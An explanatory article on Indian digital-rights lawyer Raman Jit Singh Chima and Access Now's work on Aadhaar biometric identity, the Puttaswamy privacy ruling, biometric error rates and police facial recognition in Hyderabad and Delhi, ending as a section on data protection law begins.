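# Raman Jit Singh Chima on AI, biometric surveillance and digital rights in Asia Pacific

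## Raman Jit Singh Chima, Access Now and the right to privacy in India

Raman Jit Singh Chima is an Indian lawyer who has been Asia Pacific Policy Director and Global Cybersecurity Lead of Access Now, an international non-profit that campaigns on digital rights. Digital rights are civil liberties, mainly free expression and privacy, as they apply to computers and networks. In India, much of the dispute over these rights concerns biometric data, which are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints, iris scans or face images, that let a machine recognise a person. The state holds such data on more than a billion residents under Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number, and Indian police forces use facial recognition to look for suspects. Chima and Access Now's regional team have objected to both, and to the exemptions that data protection law gives the state. They base their objections partly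 on how often these systems err and whom the errors harm, and partly on constitutional law, above all the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling that privacy is a fundamental right.

### Career

Short biographies by Access Now and conference hosts provide most of the public detail about Chima's career, and they describe his posts more fully than his work in them. According to Access Now's *Raman Jit Singh Chima (Archived Bio)*, he graduated from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore, where he co-founded the Indian Journal of Law and Technology and later became its chief editor. He worked in Google's Asia Pacific team as Policy Counsel and Government Affairs Manager, and held senior roles in industry associations. Singapore International Cyber Week's undated speaker biography, *Mr Raman Jit Singh Chima*, places the Google job in India.

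He became better known as a campaigner. In 2015 he co-founded SaveTheInternet.in, a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike. The campaign gathered more than 1.2 million signatures against telecom companies that wanted to charge different prices for different online services, and the telecom regulator then banned the practice. In August 2016, Chima and seven others from the campaign's circle founded the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) to continue the work. The IFF has since become one of India's main litigants on surveillance and online speech.

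The biographies also credit him with assisting the legal team in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, without specifying what he did. In that 2015 case the Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made "offensive" online messages a crime. The court also narrowed online platforms' duty to remove content, requiring them to act only on a court order or a lawful government notification, not on a private complaint. Chima later co-founded the Article 21 Trust, named after the constitutional guarantee of life and personal liberty. In 2019 he took up a Chevening fellowship in cybersecurity at the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom. He has also taken part in United Nations talks on state conduct in cyberspace and on a cybercrime convention.

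Chima's present position is unclear. Access Now has added the words "Archived Bio" to his profile without a date or reason, which does not establish whether or when he left, or what he does now. The text below the label still describes him in the present tense as the regional director. He was due to join a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026, for which Access Now (2026) billed him as its Global Cybersecurity Lead, and on 7 May 2026 he signed a submission to the Indian government as Asia Pacific Policy Director. Access Now's *Namrata Maheshwari* describes Maheshwari, a colleague who also signed the submission, as Asia Pacific Policy Manager, leading policy and advocacy across the region, but neither profile mentions a handover. Access Now's *Carolyn Tackett (Archived Bio)*, the profile of a campaigns director, has the same unexplained label.

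### How Access Now works in the region

Access Now has staff in several cities, including Delhi, Manila and Melbourne. It runs a round-the-clock security helpline for people at risk online, does policy work and advocacy, gives grants, intervenes in legal cases and holds the RightsCon conferences. Arzu Geybulla and Alejandro Mayoral Baños have run the organisation as co-executive directors since January 2026, as Access Now's *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026) announced.

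Much of the regional team's output is written comments on draft rules. Indian statutes often leave the detail to ministries, which publish drafts and invite responses, so ministries settle much of what matters to a digital rights group after Parliament has passed the law. On 28 September 2024, Access Now published four submissions on Indian telecom rules, covering interception, the suspension of services, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Over the next five months it commented on an Australian cybersecurity package and on Sri Lanka's draft AI strategy, and made an oral statement at a UN working group.

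In May 2026, Chima signed Access Now's *Submission on the proposed amendments to the Information Technology*, a response to a draft from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy. The draft would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice as part of the "due diligence" on which their legal immunity for users' posts depends. MeitY called the changes "clarificatory and procedural in nature". Access Now disagrees, arguing that advisories are supposed to interpret existing law, and that the ministry would be making new law without Parliament if platforms could lose their immunity by ignoring them. The submission adds that this would open another route to censorship beyond the two that *Shreya Singhal* allows. It cites as an example a March 2024 advisory in which MeitY required prior approval for AI systems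 it deemed "unreliable" or "under-tested". MeitY withdrew the advisory after widespread concern. Companies cannot plan around obligations that a minister can change or withdraw at their discretion.

That argument seems sound, though a ministry might reply that online harms move faster than legislation, and the submission proposes little to address speed beyond better consultation. It also overstates its case in places. Access Now calls India's shortest deadline for removing content, three hours, "unprecedented globally", yet since 2022 European Union law has given platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. The European rule covers only that category, so the comparison still favours Access Now, but less than the wording suggests. The submission is more careful on AI-generated images and video, for which MeitY proposed a continuous visible label. Access Now supports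 the aim but doubts the method, because people with some technical skill can alter watermarks and the absence of a label proves nothing about where a picture came from. It also asks that labels carry no data that would identify the person who made the content.

The government cut mobile internet in parts of Delhi during the farmers' protests on Republic Day, 26 January 2021. In a press release published by Scoop, *Government Orders Internet Shutdown In Delhi On India's Republic Day*, Chima said the Union Government "must stop using internet shutdowns as its go-to tool" against protest. He added that the order violated the constitution that the holiday celebrates.

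Access Now coordinates #KeepItOn, a coalition of groups that documents internet shutdowns. The Wire's *IFF Slams Delhi Internet Shutdown During Chalo Sansad Protest* (2026) reports that the coalition counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, the most of any democracy, and that India accounts for 920 of the 2,102 shutdowns (about 44%) it has documented worldwide since 2016. The count may be incomplete because it depends on shutdowns being reported, and IFF complains that the authorities rarely publish their orders on time. It also doesn't show how long shutdowns last, and one in Manipur in 2023 lasted more than two hundred days.

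Access Now also supports court cases, but in India IFF is the more visible litigant. In 2019, for instance, IFF petitioned the Supreme Court against the rules under which the government intercepts communications, and the case is still pending.

### What counts as Chima's view

Chima's interviews, talks and quoted remarks are the best evidence of what he thinks, although press officers often draft the quotations in press releases. A document he signed shows that he endorsed the text, but not which parts he wrote. Maheshwari and Faiz Naeem, a programme associate, also signed the May 2026 submission, for example. The list of publications on his profile is the weakest evidence, because it records positions that Access Now took and names no authors.

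The lists are an unreliable guide to authorship. Five of the ten most recent items on Maheshwari's profile also appear on Chima's, and the submission she signed in May 2026 is missing from hers. The 2018 and 2019 entries in Access Now's *Raman Jit Singh Chima (Archived Bio)* include several posts on Aadhaar and an October 2018 press release criticising Google, Chima's former employer, for failing to disclose a data-sharing incident. The listing is evidence only that Access Now criticised Google, not that Chima did. The same caution applies to the Aadhaar posts, where it matters more because few statements of his own are available on some of these subjects.

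### How a biometric system recognises a person

A password can be checked for an exact match, but two images of the same fingerprint are never identical, because pressure, moisture, dirt and wear change the image each time. Faces vary even more, with light, angle and age. Biometric systems therefore estimate how similar two samples are, and someone has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

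At enrolment, a sensor captures an image, and software reduces it to a template, a compact numerical description. A fingerprint template typically records where ridges end or fork, while a face template is usually a list of a few hundred numbers that a neural network computes from the image. To check a new sample later, the system makes a second template in the same way and compares the two, producing a match score that rises with their similarity. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the system reports a match.

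Two errors can follow. A false match occurs when samples from different people score above the threshold. A false rejection occurs when two samples from the same person score below it. Take an invented system with scores from 0 to 100. Comparisons between different people average 40 and comparisons of a person with themselves average 80, both spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The operator can then choose among outcomes like these:

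| Threshold | False matches per 10,000 comparisons of different people | False rejections per 10,000 comparisons of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,587 | 13 |
| 60 | 228 | 228 |
| 70 | 13 | 1,587 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 removes most of the false matches but multiplies the false rejections by seven. Better sensors and software reduce both errors by separating the two curves, but for any given system, changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. A buyer therefore needs to know both error rates, which a vendor's single accuracy figure doesn't show. The threshold also affects who bears the mistakes. At a bank, a low threshold lets impostors in, while a high one turns away customers with worn fingertips.

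The risk of a false match depends on whether the system is used for verification or identification. Verification compares one person's sample with the one record they claim as theirs, as when a phone checks its owner's face, so there is only one chance of a false match. Identification searches many records to find out whose sample it is, and each record adds another chance. If the false match rate is *p* and the database holds *N* records of other people, a search will produce *Np* false matches on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming that the errors are independent. If *p* is one in a million, a search of a million records will return at least one wrong person about 63% of the time, and a search of ten million will return about ten wrong people on average.

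An operator can lower that number by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss the right person more often. If the right person is not in the database, every name the search returns is wrong. Someone who fails verification normally knows it and can try again or show another document, if the rules allow one, but someone whom a search wrongly picks out may never learn that it took place. This is particularly true of face searches, because a camera can capture faces at a distance and without consent.

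### The Puttaswamy judgment and the proportionality test

Indian lawyers turn to *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* to determine whether a government may run such a system. Puttaswamy, a retired High Court judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012. The government answered that the constitution contained no right to privacy, and two precedents supported its position. In *M.P. Sharma* (1954), a case about searches and seizures, eight judges had declined to read such a right into the constitution. In *Kharak Singh* (1962), six judges had struck down police night visits to the home of a man under surveillance, but a majority held that privacy as such was not a guaranteed right. Only a larger bench could overrule these decisions, so nine judges heard the question.

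The nine judges ruled unanimously on 24 August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, derived from the guarantee of life and personal liberty in Article 21 and from the constitution's other freedoms. The government had argued, among other things, that welfare for the poor should outweigh a privacy claim that mattered mostly to the well-off. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, who wrote for four of the judges, rejected the idea that poor people need economic rights and not civil ones. He treated control over information about oneself as part of privacy, so the right covers databases as well as police searches, and he urged the government to create a data protection regime. The bench did not rule on Aadhaar, which a smaller bench decided in 2018.

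The right to privacy is not absolute. Chandrachud set out three conditions that a state intrusion must meet, and Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added a fourth in a separate opinion. The 2018 bench split proportionality into finer stages. The combined test is roughly as follows, applied to an imaginary state government that wants fingerprints from everyone who joins a public library.

1. **Legality.** A law must authorise the intrusion. A circular from the libraries department would fail here, because an executive instruction without a statute behind it does not count as law for this purpose.
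2. **Legitimate aim.** The state must pursue a proper purpose. Preventing the theft of books would qualify. Chandrachud's own examples include national security, the investigation of crime and stopping the waste of welfare benefits, so most governments will pass this stage easily.
3. **Suitability.** The measure must have a rational connection to the aim. Fingerprints do tie a borrower to a book, so the scheme survives.
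4. **Necessity.** No less intrusive measure should serve the aim equally well. The scheme probably fails at this point, since a card with a photograph would do.
5. **Balance.** Even a necessary measure must not cost people more in rights than the public gains from it.
6. **Safeguards.** Kaul required procedural guarantees against abuse. For the library these might include a limit on how long it keeps the prints and a bar on passing them to the police.

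The order matters in practice because a challenger who wins on legality need not prove anything about error rates or alternatives. This is one reason Access Now so often begins by asking which statute permits a measure. But such a win can be short-lived, because a government with a majority in Parliament can pass the missing law. The dispute then moves to necessity, on which the 2017 opinions give less guidance. Chandrachud's wording requires a rational link between means and ends, which is easier to show than that the state chose the least intrusive option. Other judges wanted stricter review for at least some intrusions. The result also depends heavily on the evidence a court requires. Necessity is easy to show if the court accepts the state's own figures on fraud prevented or suspects found, but few large biometric databases would pass without difficulty if the state had to prove that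 a less intrusive system would have failed.

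## Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system

Aadhaar is the largest biometric database in the world. Misra (2019), in *Lesson from Aadhaar*, put its coverage at about 16% of the world's population. The government ran it under an executive order, without a statute, until Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016.

### Enrolment and authentication

At an enrolment centre, an operator records a person's name, date of birth, gender and address, scans ten fingerprints and both irises, and takes a photograph. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the programme, then searches the new biometrics against those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody gets two Aadhaar numbers. If it finds no duplicate, it issues a number and stores the record in its Central Identities Data Repository.

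A search this large is prone to false matches, so engineers added iris scans to the fingerprints to reduce them. In the Access Now report *Busting the Dangerous Myths of Big ID Programs*, Sawhney, Chima and Aggarwal (2021) write that UIDAI has still rejected almost 69 million enrolments. They cite this figure as evidence of false matches but give no breakdown, and it presumably includes people who really did enrol twice.

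Everyday use of Aadhaar relies on one-to-one matching, which compares a person's biometrics with the record held under their Aadhaar number. India's public distribution system, for example, supplies cheap or free grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. An official must first link each family member's Aadhaar number to the ration card, a step known as "seeding". At the shop, the customer puts a finger on a reader, and the dealer's machine sends the print and the Aadhaar number to the central repository. If the print matches, the machine records a sale and the dealer hands over the grain. A village pensioner may use much the same process to withdraw cash from an Aadhaar-linked account through a banking agent.

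A ration transaction will fail if the Aadhaar number is mistyped, the connection is down, the server has a fault or the scanner can't read the person's fingerprint. Manual labour and illness can both change fingerprints, as Global Voices' *#MarginalizedAadhaar* (2020) explains, so the people the scanner rejects are often those who most need rations.

UIDAI has responded by adding other biometrics. In June 2026, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported that one district had put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration depots for elderly people and labourers. Anyone who has had a lens fitted since enrolling must update their record first, which is a drawback because elderly people are also the most likely to have had cataract surgery.

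Face authentication compares a live image with the stored photograph. Pensioners have been able to use it since 2021 to prove that they are alive. In September 2026, UIDAI released software that lets banks run the check on their own servers, according to Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK*. Around the start of October, it extended face authentication to ration distribution, according to the Hindi newspaper Patrika. Simte (2025), in *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine*, discusses an April 2025 case in which people with facial injuries and other conditions had lost access to services because they could not pass face and video checks. In response, the Supreme Court declared a fundamental right to inclusive digital access.

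### The 2018 ruling and the 2019 amendment

On 26 September 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but limited its uses. Justice Chandrachud dissented, holding that the whole project was unconstitutional and that the government should delete the database. Access Now's *Supreme Court of India rules to restrict world's largest digital identity framework* (2018) welcomed the limits, including an end to compulsory Aadhaar for school admissions and several national exams, and a right for individuals to bring complaints about breaches. Its main criticism was that the Court kept Section 7 of the Act, which lets the state refuse a subsidy or benefit to anyone who does not authenticate.

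Within months the government proposed amendments. The first bill lapsed before the 2019 election, an ordinance followed in March, and Parliament passed a new bill in July.

| Use of Aadhaar | 2018 ruling | 2019 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Government benefits | The state may require it | No change |
| Income tax | The state may require it | No change |
| Bank accounts and mobile numbers | The state may not force people to link them | Customers may choose it as proof of identity |
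| Other services | Any use needs a specific law, open to review for proportionality | Authentication is compulsory if a law made by Parliament requires it |

In HuffPost India's *Aadhaar Amendment* (2019), Chima objected that the first bill was "attempting to work around" the Court's restrictions on private companies. He also pointed out that the bill was inconsistent with the government's reason for passing the 2016 Act as a money bill, a type of bill that the upper house cannot block. The government had argued that the Act concerned public spending, which leaves little room for letting companies use the system.

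He developed the criticism in February 2019 in *As Aadhaar amendment Bill lapses*, a Scroll.in article he wrote with his colleague Naman Aggarwal. Of the three Aadhaar posts on his profile from 2018 and 2019, only this one can be firmly attributed to him, because Scroll.in printed both names.

Aggarwal and Chima argued that the government could not repair a badly designed identity system with "periodic patches". One patch was offline verification, in which people prove who they are with a digitally signed file instead of a query to the central database. They accepted that this might be less centralised, but someone still has to create and download the file, and many people who depend on Aadhaar have poor connections and little experience with computers. They also objected that UIDAI runs the system, regulates the companies that use it and hears the complaints about it. ThePrint published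 an analysis from outside the campaign that made the same criticism and expressed doubt that UIDAI would report its own lapses.

Access Now went further in a June 2019 post on the revived bill, saying that it would undo the privacy principles the Court had adopted. The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, told Parliament that the bill complied strictly with the ruling and was "completely voluntary" (Lokmat Times, *Aadhar Bill in compliance with SC order, completely voluntary*, 2019). His claim had some legal basis, since the Court had objected to compulsory linking and had left room for uses that a specific law authorised. The amendment also let individuals complain in some circumstances. But people have little real choice if a shop assistant insists on Aadhaar, and the clause on compulsory authentication covered "any service". "Undo" overstates the amendment's immediate effect, but it was a fair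 warning of where the law was heading. In 2023 the government proposed letting more private bodies authenticate people, and Access Now and three other groups objected (Biometric Update, *Proposal to change Aadhaar authentication rules faces more opposition*). The government adopted rules to that effect in January 2025.

### The argument against "Big ID"

Sawhney, Chima and Aggarwal made a broader case in a report in October 2021. They use "Big ID" to mean a programme that gives every resident one number for many purposes, stores their biometrics centrally and checks identity against that store. The press release, published by Scoop as *Big ID, Bad Idea*, quotes Sawhney and another colleague, Verónica Arroyo, but not Chima. The report is still one of the best sources for Chima's views on Aadhaar because he is named on it.

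The paper first distinguishes legal identity from digital identity. A state can recognise someone with a paper birth certificate, and no database will help people whom a state refuses to recognise. In Myanmar, for example, the official card issued to the Rohingya marks them out for worse treatment. A digital record can even take recognition away, as when officials in Rajasthan struck thousands of living pensioners off the rolls as dead. This shows that legal identity doesn't require a system like Aadhaar, though a country with poor paper records might still benefit from one.

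They also deny that the state always needs to establish that each person is unique. A teacher can take attendance by calling names, and a pupil sitting an exam at another school can show a card. Neither check requires searching a national database. A scheme that gives each person one ration must prevent double claims, but its own register might be enough.

Sawhney and colleagues' most persuasive argument concerns linked databases. If a clinic, a ration office and an election office each keep a list of names, matching the lists is slow and unreliable, because many people share names and clerks spell them differently. Once each list includes people's 12-digit Aadhaar numbers, a computer can join them almost instantly. UIDAI told the Supreme Court that its design "precludes even the possibility of profiling individuals", since it does not record what a transaction was for. Sawhney and colleagues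 reply that the danger lies in other departments' databases, where the number has been added, a practice called seeding, sometimes without the person's consent. Several states had used enrolment data to build "resident data hubs" that promised a "360 degree view" of each person. The Court ordered the states to delete that data, but according to Sawhney and colleagues, governments then built similar registries under other names.

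### Who loses benefits

By 2021 the government had made 312 schemes conditional on Aadhaar enrolment, according to The Wire's *Digital exclusion*. The article also describes an elderly woman who went without rations and a pension for the last 16 months of her life after her authentication failed. UIDAI has refused freedom of information requests for the number of failed authentications, so estimates have to come from outside surveys. In one survey of rural employment workers, 40% of those who collected wages through biometric banking agents had experienced a failure, though the share of attempts that fail could be much lower.

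The best evidence comes from the eastern state of Jharkhand. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied a randomised rollout in which ration shops in 87 of 132 subdistricts began requiring biometric authentication before the rest. The requirement alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government supplies but cardholders never receive. It raised the average household's cost of collecting rations by 17%, and people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

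Leakage fell only after July 2017, when the state began to reduce dealers' next delivery by the amount of grain they had not distributed, according to the new digital records. Many dealers no longer had the grain, and some passed the shortage on to customers. In the first month another 1.6 million people received nothing, and the state suspended the policy within four months. The three economists conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

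Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute the first half of that conclusion in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, though both teams agree on the harm. Their June 2017 survey of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages had found "pain without gain". They point out that the drop in leakage came from a before-and-after comparison, not from the randomised part of the study, and that it faded within three months. They seem right that the experiment itself provides no evidence of an anti-corruption benefit.

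The Big ID report draws on the Jharkhand study at least three times, describing it as "a recent study", a J-PAL survey and a randomised trial, so a reader could easily mistake it for three independent findings. The report also applies the 10% loss to beneficiaries in general.

Biometric payments worked better in Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity*, by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, evaluated smartcards for wages and pensions there, across 157 subdistricts and 19 million people. The cards made payments faster and less corrupt without reducing access. The state kept paying people who had no card, which probably explains much of the difference.

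### The government's case

In Aadhaar's favour, the government can cite its scale, with more than 1.2 billion numbers issued by 2019. However, Eastern Eye's *Ten years on, India's biometric ID excludes homeless, transgender people* cites an estimate by the consultancy Dalberg that 102 million people still had no number, including 30% of homeless people. Officials also argued that Aadhaar would give papers to millions who had never had any. The evidence for this is weaker, since figures published in 2015 show that only 0.03% of enrolments used the "introducer" route, by which an existing holder vouches for someone without documents. That figure probably understates the benefit, because a migrant who could enrol with a village ration card might have found the card of little use in a distant city.

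Biometric Update's *UN panel praises financial inclusion gains from India's biometric digital ID system* reports that a United Nations panel credited India with 300 million new bank accounts in three years, largely because of services built on its digital identity and payment systems. Access Now responds that poor people most often say they don't have an account because they lack money.

The claim that Aadhaar saves money is the most disputed. In 2016 the World Bank wrote that Aadhaar could save India more than $11 billion a year, and the government relied on this figure in the Supreme Court. Critics found that the figure matched the total value of the welfare payments concerned, not the amount lost to fraud. According to Sawhney and colleagues, the Bank later quietly withdrew the figure.

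Savings estimates based on cancelled ration cards can also mislead, because they can count food withheld from real families. In Jharkhand, Muralidharan and colleagues found that close to 88% of cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, as The Wire reported. At that rate, if a state cancelled 100 unlinked cards, each worth 500 rupees a month, and reported a monthly saving of 50,000 rupees, only 6,000 rupees would come from fake cards. The other 44,000 would be food that real families stopped receiving. A few of those families may not have been eligible, but Drèze and his co-authors note that most rural households in Jharkhand are.

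### What better technology could fix

Better sensors would help labourers with worn fingertips, and better networks would help villages without a signal. Officials could prevent much of the remaining exclusion by accepting another document when authentication fails. The social justice ministry issued a notification on 14 October 2026 allowing alternatives for its schemes, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). How much this helps will depend on whether local officials follow it.

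Even a system that never made a mistake would leave a good deal of corruption in place, because a dealer can authenticate the right customer, record 20 kilograms of rice and hand over 15. Accuracy also wouldn't give people a real choice about enrolling when their food depends on it, or give UIDAI an independent regulator. It would strengthen the objection to linked databases, since a more reliable identifier produces more reliable profiles. Engineers cannot resolve this part of Chima's case, which requires legal limits on which databases may hold the number and who may link them.

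### #WhyID and the export of the model

Access Now's #WhyID campaign began as an open letter to development banks, United Nations bodies, aid funders and governments. Nearly 100 organisations had backed it by 2021. They ask the letter's recipients to show why a digital identity programme is necessary before discussing how to build one, and to publish evidence of the benefits. The worry is that Aadhaar's promoters present it as a proven success to poorer countries, which may then copy the database without strong courts or a data protection law. India had no such law when it built Aadhaar. Sawhney and colleagues cite Afghanistan as a warning of what can happen when a government falls and its successor inherits the records.

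Indian citizens and groups repeated the warning in December 2025 in Progressive International's *Beware of Aadhaar* (2025), which calls the number "as good as compulsory". Macdonald (2026) reports in *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use* that UIDAI is testing whether Aadhaar can work with other countries' systems. When Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a compulsory identity law in 2019, it relied heavily on Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case.

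## Police facial recognition and the state's exemptions from data protection law

Everyday Aadhaar checks are one-to-one, but police face searches are one-to-many and can include people under no suspicion. The first Indian lawsuit against such searches came from Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state.

### S.Q. Masood's case

In May 2021, during the second wave of Covid-19, two police officers stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, as he rode home on a scooter with his father-in-law. They told both men to remove their masks and photographed them with a tablet. Masood asked why but got no answer, according to The Record's *Meet the man who sued an Indian state over police facial recognition*. He is Muslim and has worked with minority groups that the police often target. He said in Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* that he feared a wrong match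 would expose him to harassment.

The tablet carried TSCOP, an app that Telangana's police have used since 2018. An officer photographs a face, and the app compares it with images in the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), a national police database. CCTNS holds millions of images of convicted, wanted and missing people, and of people the police have merely arrested.

Masood sent the police commissioner a legal notice asking which law allowed the photograph, how long the police would store it and who could see it. He received no reply and sued Telangana in December 2021. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT* summarises his petition, which the foundation helped to draft. Masood argues that the system has no basis in law, is unnecessary and disproportionate, and lacks safeguards against misuse. These arguments closely follow the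 Puttaswamy test.

The commissioner, C.V. Anand, defended the system in an affidavit that MediaNama (2023) reviewed. He relied on the general police duty to prevent serious crime and on the 1920 and 2022 statutes about identifying prisoners. He said that officers scan only people who behave suspiciously or seem likely to be involved in a crime, and that the system cannot track the public at large.

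The legal argument looks weak. The 2022 statute did not exist when the police photographed Masood, and IFF points out that the 1920 statute allowed photographs only of people under arrest or convicted of a crime. A duty to prevent crime doesn't obviously include a power to collect biometric data from passers-by.

The police have also said repeatedly that they do not keep images that produce no match. If true, that would answer part of Masood's complaint, but he has no way to check. Anand's affidavit mentions "adequate safeguards" without describing them. He also contradicted the affidavit at a press meeting in December 2022, where he said, "We don't use FRS [facial recognition system] as it amounts to human rights violation", according to South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023).

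The case was still pending in January 2023, and the High Court does not appear to have ruled since. The police have meanwhile expanded their use of the technology. Farooq (2026), in *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*, describes planned vehicles that will count crowds and identify offenders by their faces, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance about tracking the public. Mithun MK (2026) reports in *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app* that Anand, now head of the state police, launched an app in October 2026 that searches more than 980,000 photographs in about 15 seconds.

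In November 2026 the same High Court restricted the use of "rowdy sheets", an older form of surveillance in which police keep a file on someone they regard as a habitual troublemaker. It held that past criminal cases alone cannot justify such surveillance (James, 2026, *Past Criminal Cases Alone Can't Justify Police Surveillance*). Although the ruling doesn't concern facial recognition, it may help Masood because it requires the police to justify watching a particular person.

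### Chima's comments and the call for a ban

In early 2022, Chima told The Record that India was "one of the more aggressive markets and customers of facial recognition tech" and that cameras were "radically altering" everyday life. He said people in Hyderabad, Delhi and, to some extent, Mumbai were living under some form of surveillance. He added that even the United Kingdom, one of the world's largest CCTV markets, legally requires operators to disclose where their cameras are.

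The comparison is fair for ordinary cameras but makes Britain's record on facial recognition look better than it is. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

Chima did not call for a ban in these comments, but Access Now supports one. In June 2021 it joined more than 170 organisations in an open letter demanding an outright ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance. The letter is mainly about one-to-many identification. The signatories argue that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat. Chima's remark about Britain, by contrast, implies that disclosure rules would at least be an improvement. He may well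 support the ban too, but neither that remark nor his role at Access Now shows that he does.

The Reporters' Collective's *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India* contrasts India with the European Union, whose ban on real-time facial recognition in public spaces took effect in February 2025. The ban has exceptions for the police, including searches for missing people and for suspects in some serious crimes, so it also falls short of what Access Now wants.

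### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose the police scan 100,000 people at a railway station, 50 of whom are wanted. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would produce 45 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would not be wanted. If only five people were wanted, about 96% of the alerts would be wrong.

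An error rate of 0.1% per person is also hard to achieve when the database is large. The new Telangana app compares each face with about 980,000 photographs. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of the people scanned, it would have to limit false matches to about one in a billion comparisons, assuming that errors are independent.

A wrong alert delays someone by a few minutes if an officer looks at the two photographs, sees the mistake and apologises, but it does far more harm if the officer treats the alert as proof.

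### Evidence from Delhi

In July 2026, students protested at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over leaked exam papers, and the police used facial recognition on the crowd. Bar and Bench's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that Delhi Police told the Supreme Court they had identified 2,873 people there with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. On 1 September, the Court quashed the criminal cases arising from the protests but let the government proceed against those 2,873 people.

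Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports that at least 25 of the people identified were in jail at the time. Only 205 people were checked, according to Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary on an exam-preparation site. At least 12% of the names checked were therefore wrong. Dividing by the total of 2,873 instead would understate the error rate, at less than 1%. Prison records also would not show mistakes about people who were not in jail that day.

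The 12% can't be generalized to the whole list, because everyone in the sample was accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or a sexual offence against a child, and such people are more likely than most to be in prison. The cause is also uncertain. The software may have confused two faces, or the database may have had the wrong name on a photograph. Better matching software would fix only the first problem.

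Delhi Police treat a match as positive at 80%, according to records that IFF obtained and The Indian Express (2022) reviewed. Although labelled an "accuracy rate" in the records, the figure is presumably a similarity score, so it would not mean that 80% of matches are correct. ThePrint reported that an information commissioner rejected the police's grounds for withholding other details of their use of the technology and ordered them to answer again.

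The most serious evidence concerns arrests after the riots in northeast Delhi in February 2020. The Wire and the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* describes people the police arrested solely on the basis of facial recognition, without solid corroborating evidence. One man, whom the reporters call Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail before a court granted him bail. Bail doesn't prove that the match was wrong, but he was jailed for all that time before a trial could test it.

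### The police's case for the technology

Delhi Police told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that their use of facial recognition software was proportionate. They said the software captures only people with a record of serious offences, and that officers always verify that a person was at the site before acting on a match (reported in Jain, 2026, *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal*).

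Field verification could prevent many wrongful arrests, but the police gave the Court their list before they had finished verifying it, and no published standard governs how they verify it. The list also casts doubt on the claim about serious offences, since Civilsdaily reports that 1,884 of the 2,873 on it were in a catch-all category of other offences. And the software has to scan everyone's face to find the people with records.

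The police also credit the system with helping to solve 16 cases at Delhi's Sarai Rohilla police station and 13 at Bara Hindu Rao, according to police data in The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*. Some of these cases might have gone unsolved without it. But the figures don't include the number of searches or false alerts, so they can't show how reliable the system is. Some years earlier, Delhi officers told The Hindu that their software could "marginally narrow down suspects at best".

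The government also argues more broadly that India has too few police officers and needs facial recognition to prevent crime and find missing children. Finding children is probably the most sympathetic use, and Hyderabad's police cite a Delhi High Court case that accepted it. In 2018, though, Delhi Police told that court that their software was only 2% accurate in finding missing children. Facial recognition has improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to present systems. It matters more that Delhi Police acquired the software to trace children and later used it on demonstrators.

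Kava and Karunakaran point out in *Explained* that India still has no dedicated law on facial recognition. A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament's upper house, has asked the Supreme Court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes such a law. On 13 August 2026 the Court agreed to hear his petition with earlier ones on the issue, according to The Siasat Daily's *SC to hear plea over facial recognition at Jantar Mantar protest* (2026). Rahim says Delhi Police have confirmed that they never carried out a privacy impact assessment, which examines a system's risks to privacy before it is used.

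Even a perfectly accurate system could discourage people from protesting. During an earlier wave of demonstrations in Delhi, one woman drew a popular online cartoon about cheap ways for protesters to hide their faces, according to The News International's *India's use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir*. She did not know what the authorities would do with her data.

### Five versions of a data protection law

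Masood wanted to know where his photograph was, who could see it and when the police would delete it. Data protection laws usually give people a right to this information and a regulator to enforce it. This is partly why Chima and Access Now have worked so hard to get India to adopt such a law. Their main difficulty has been the exemptions for the state.

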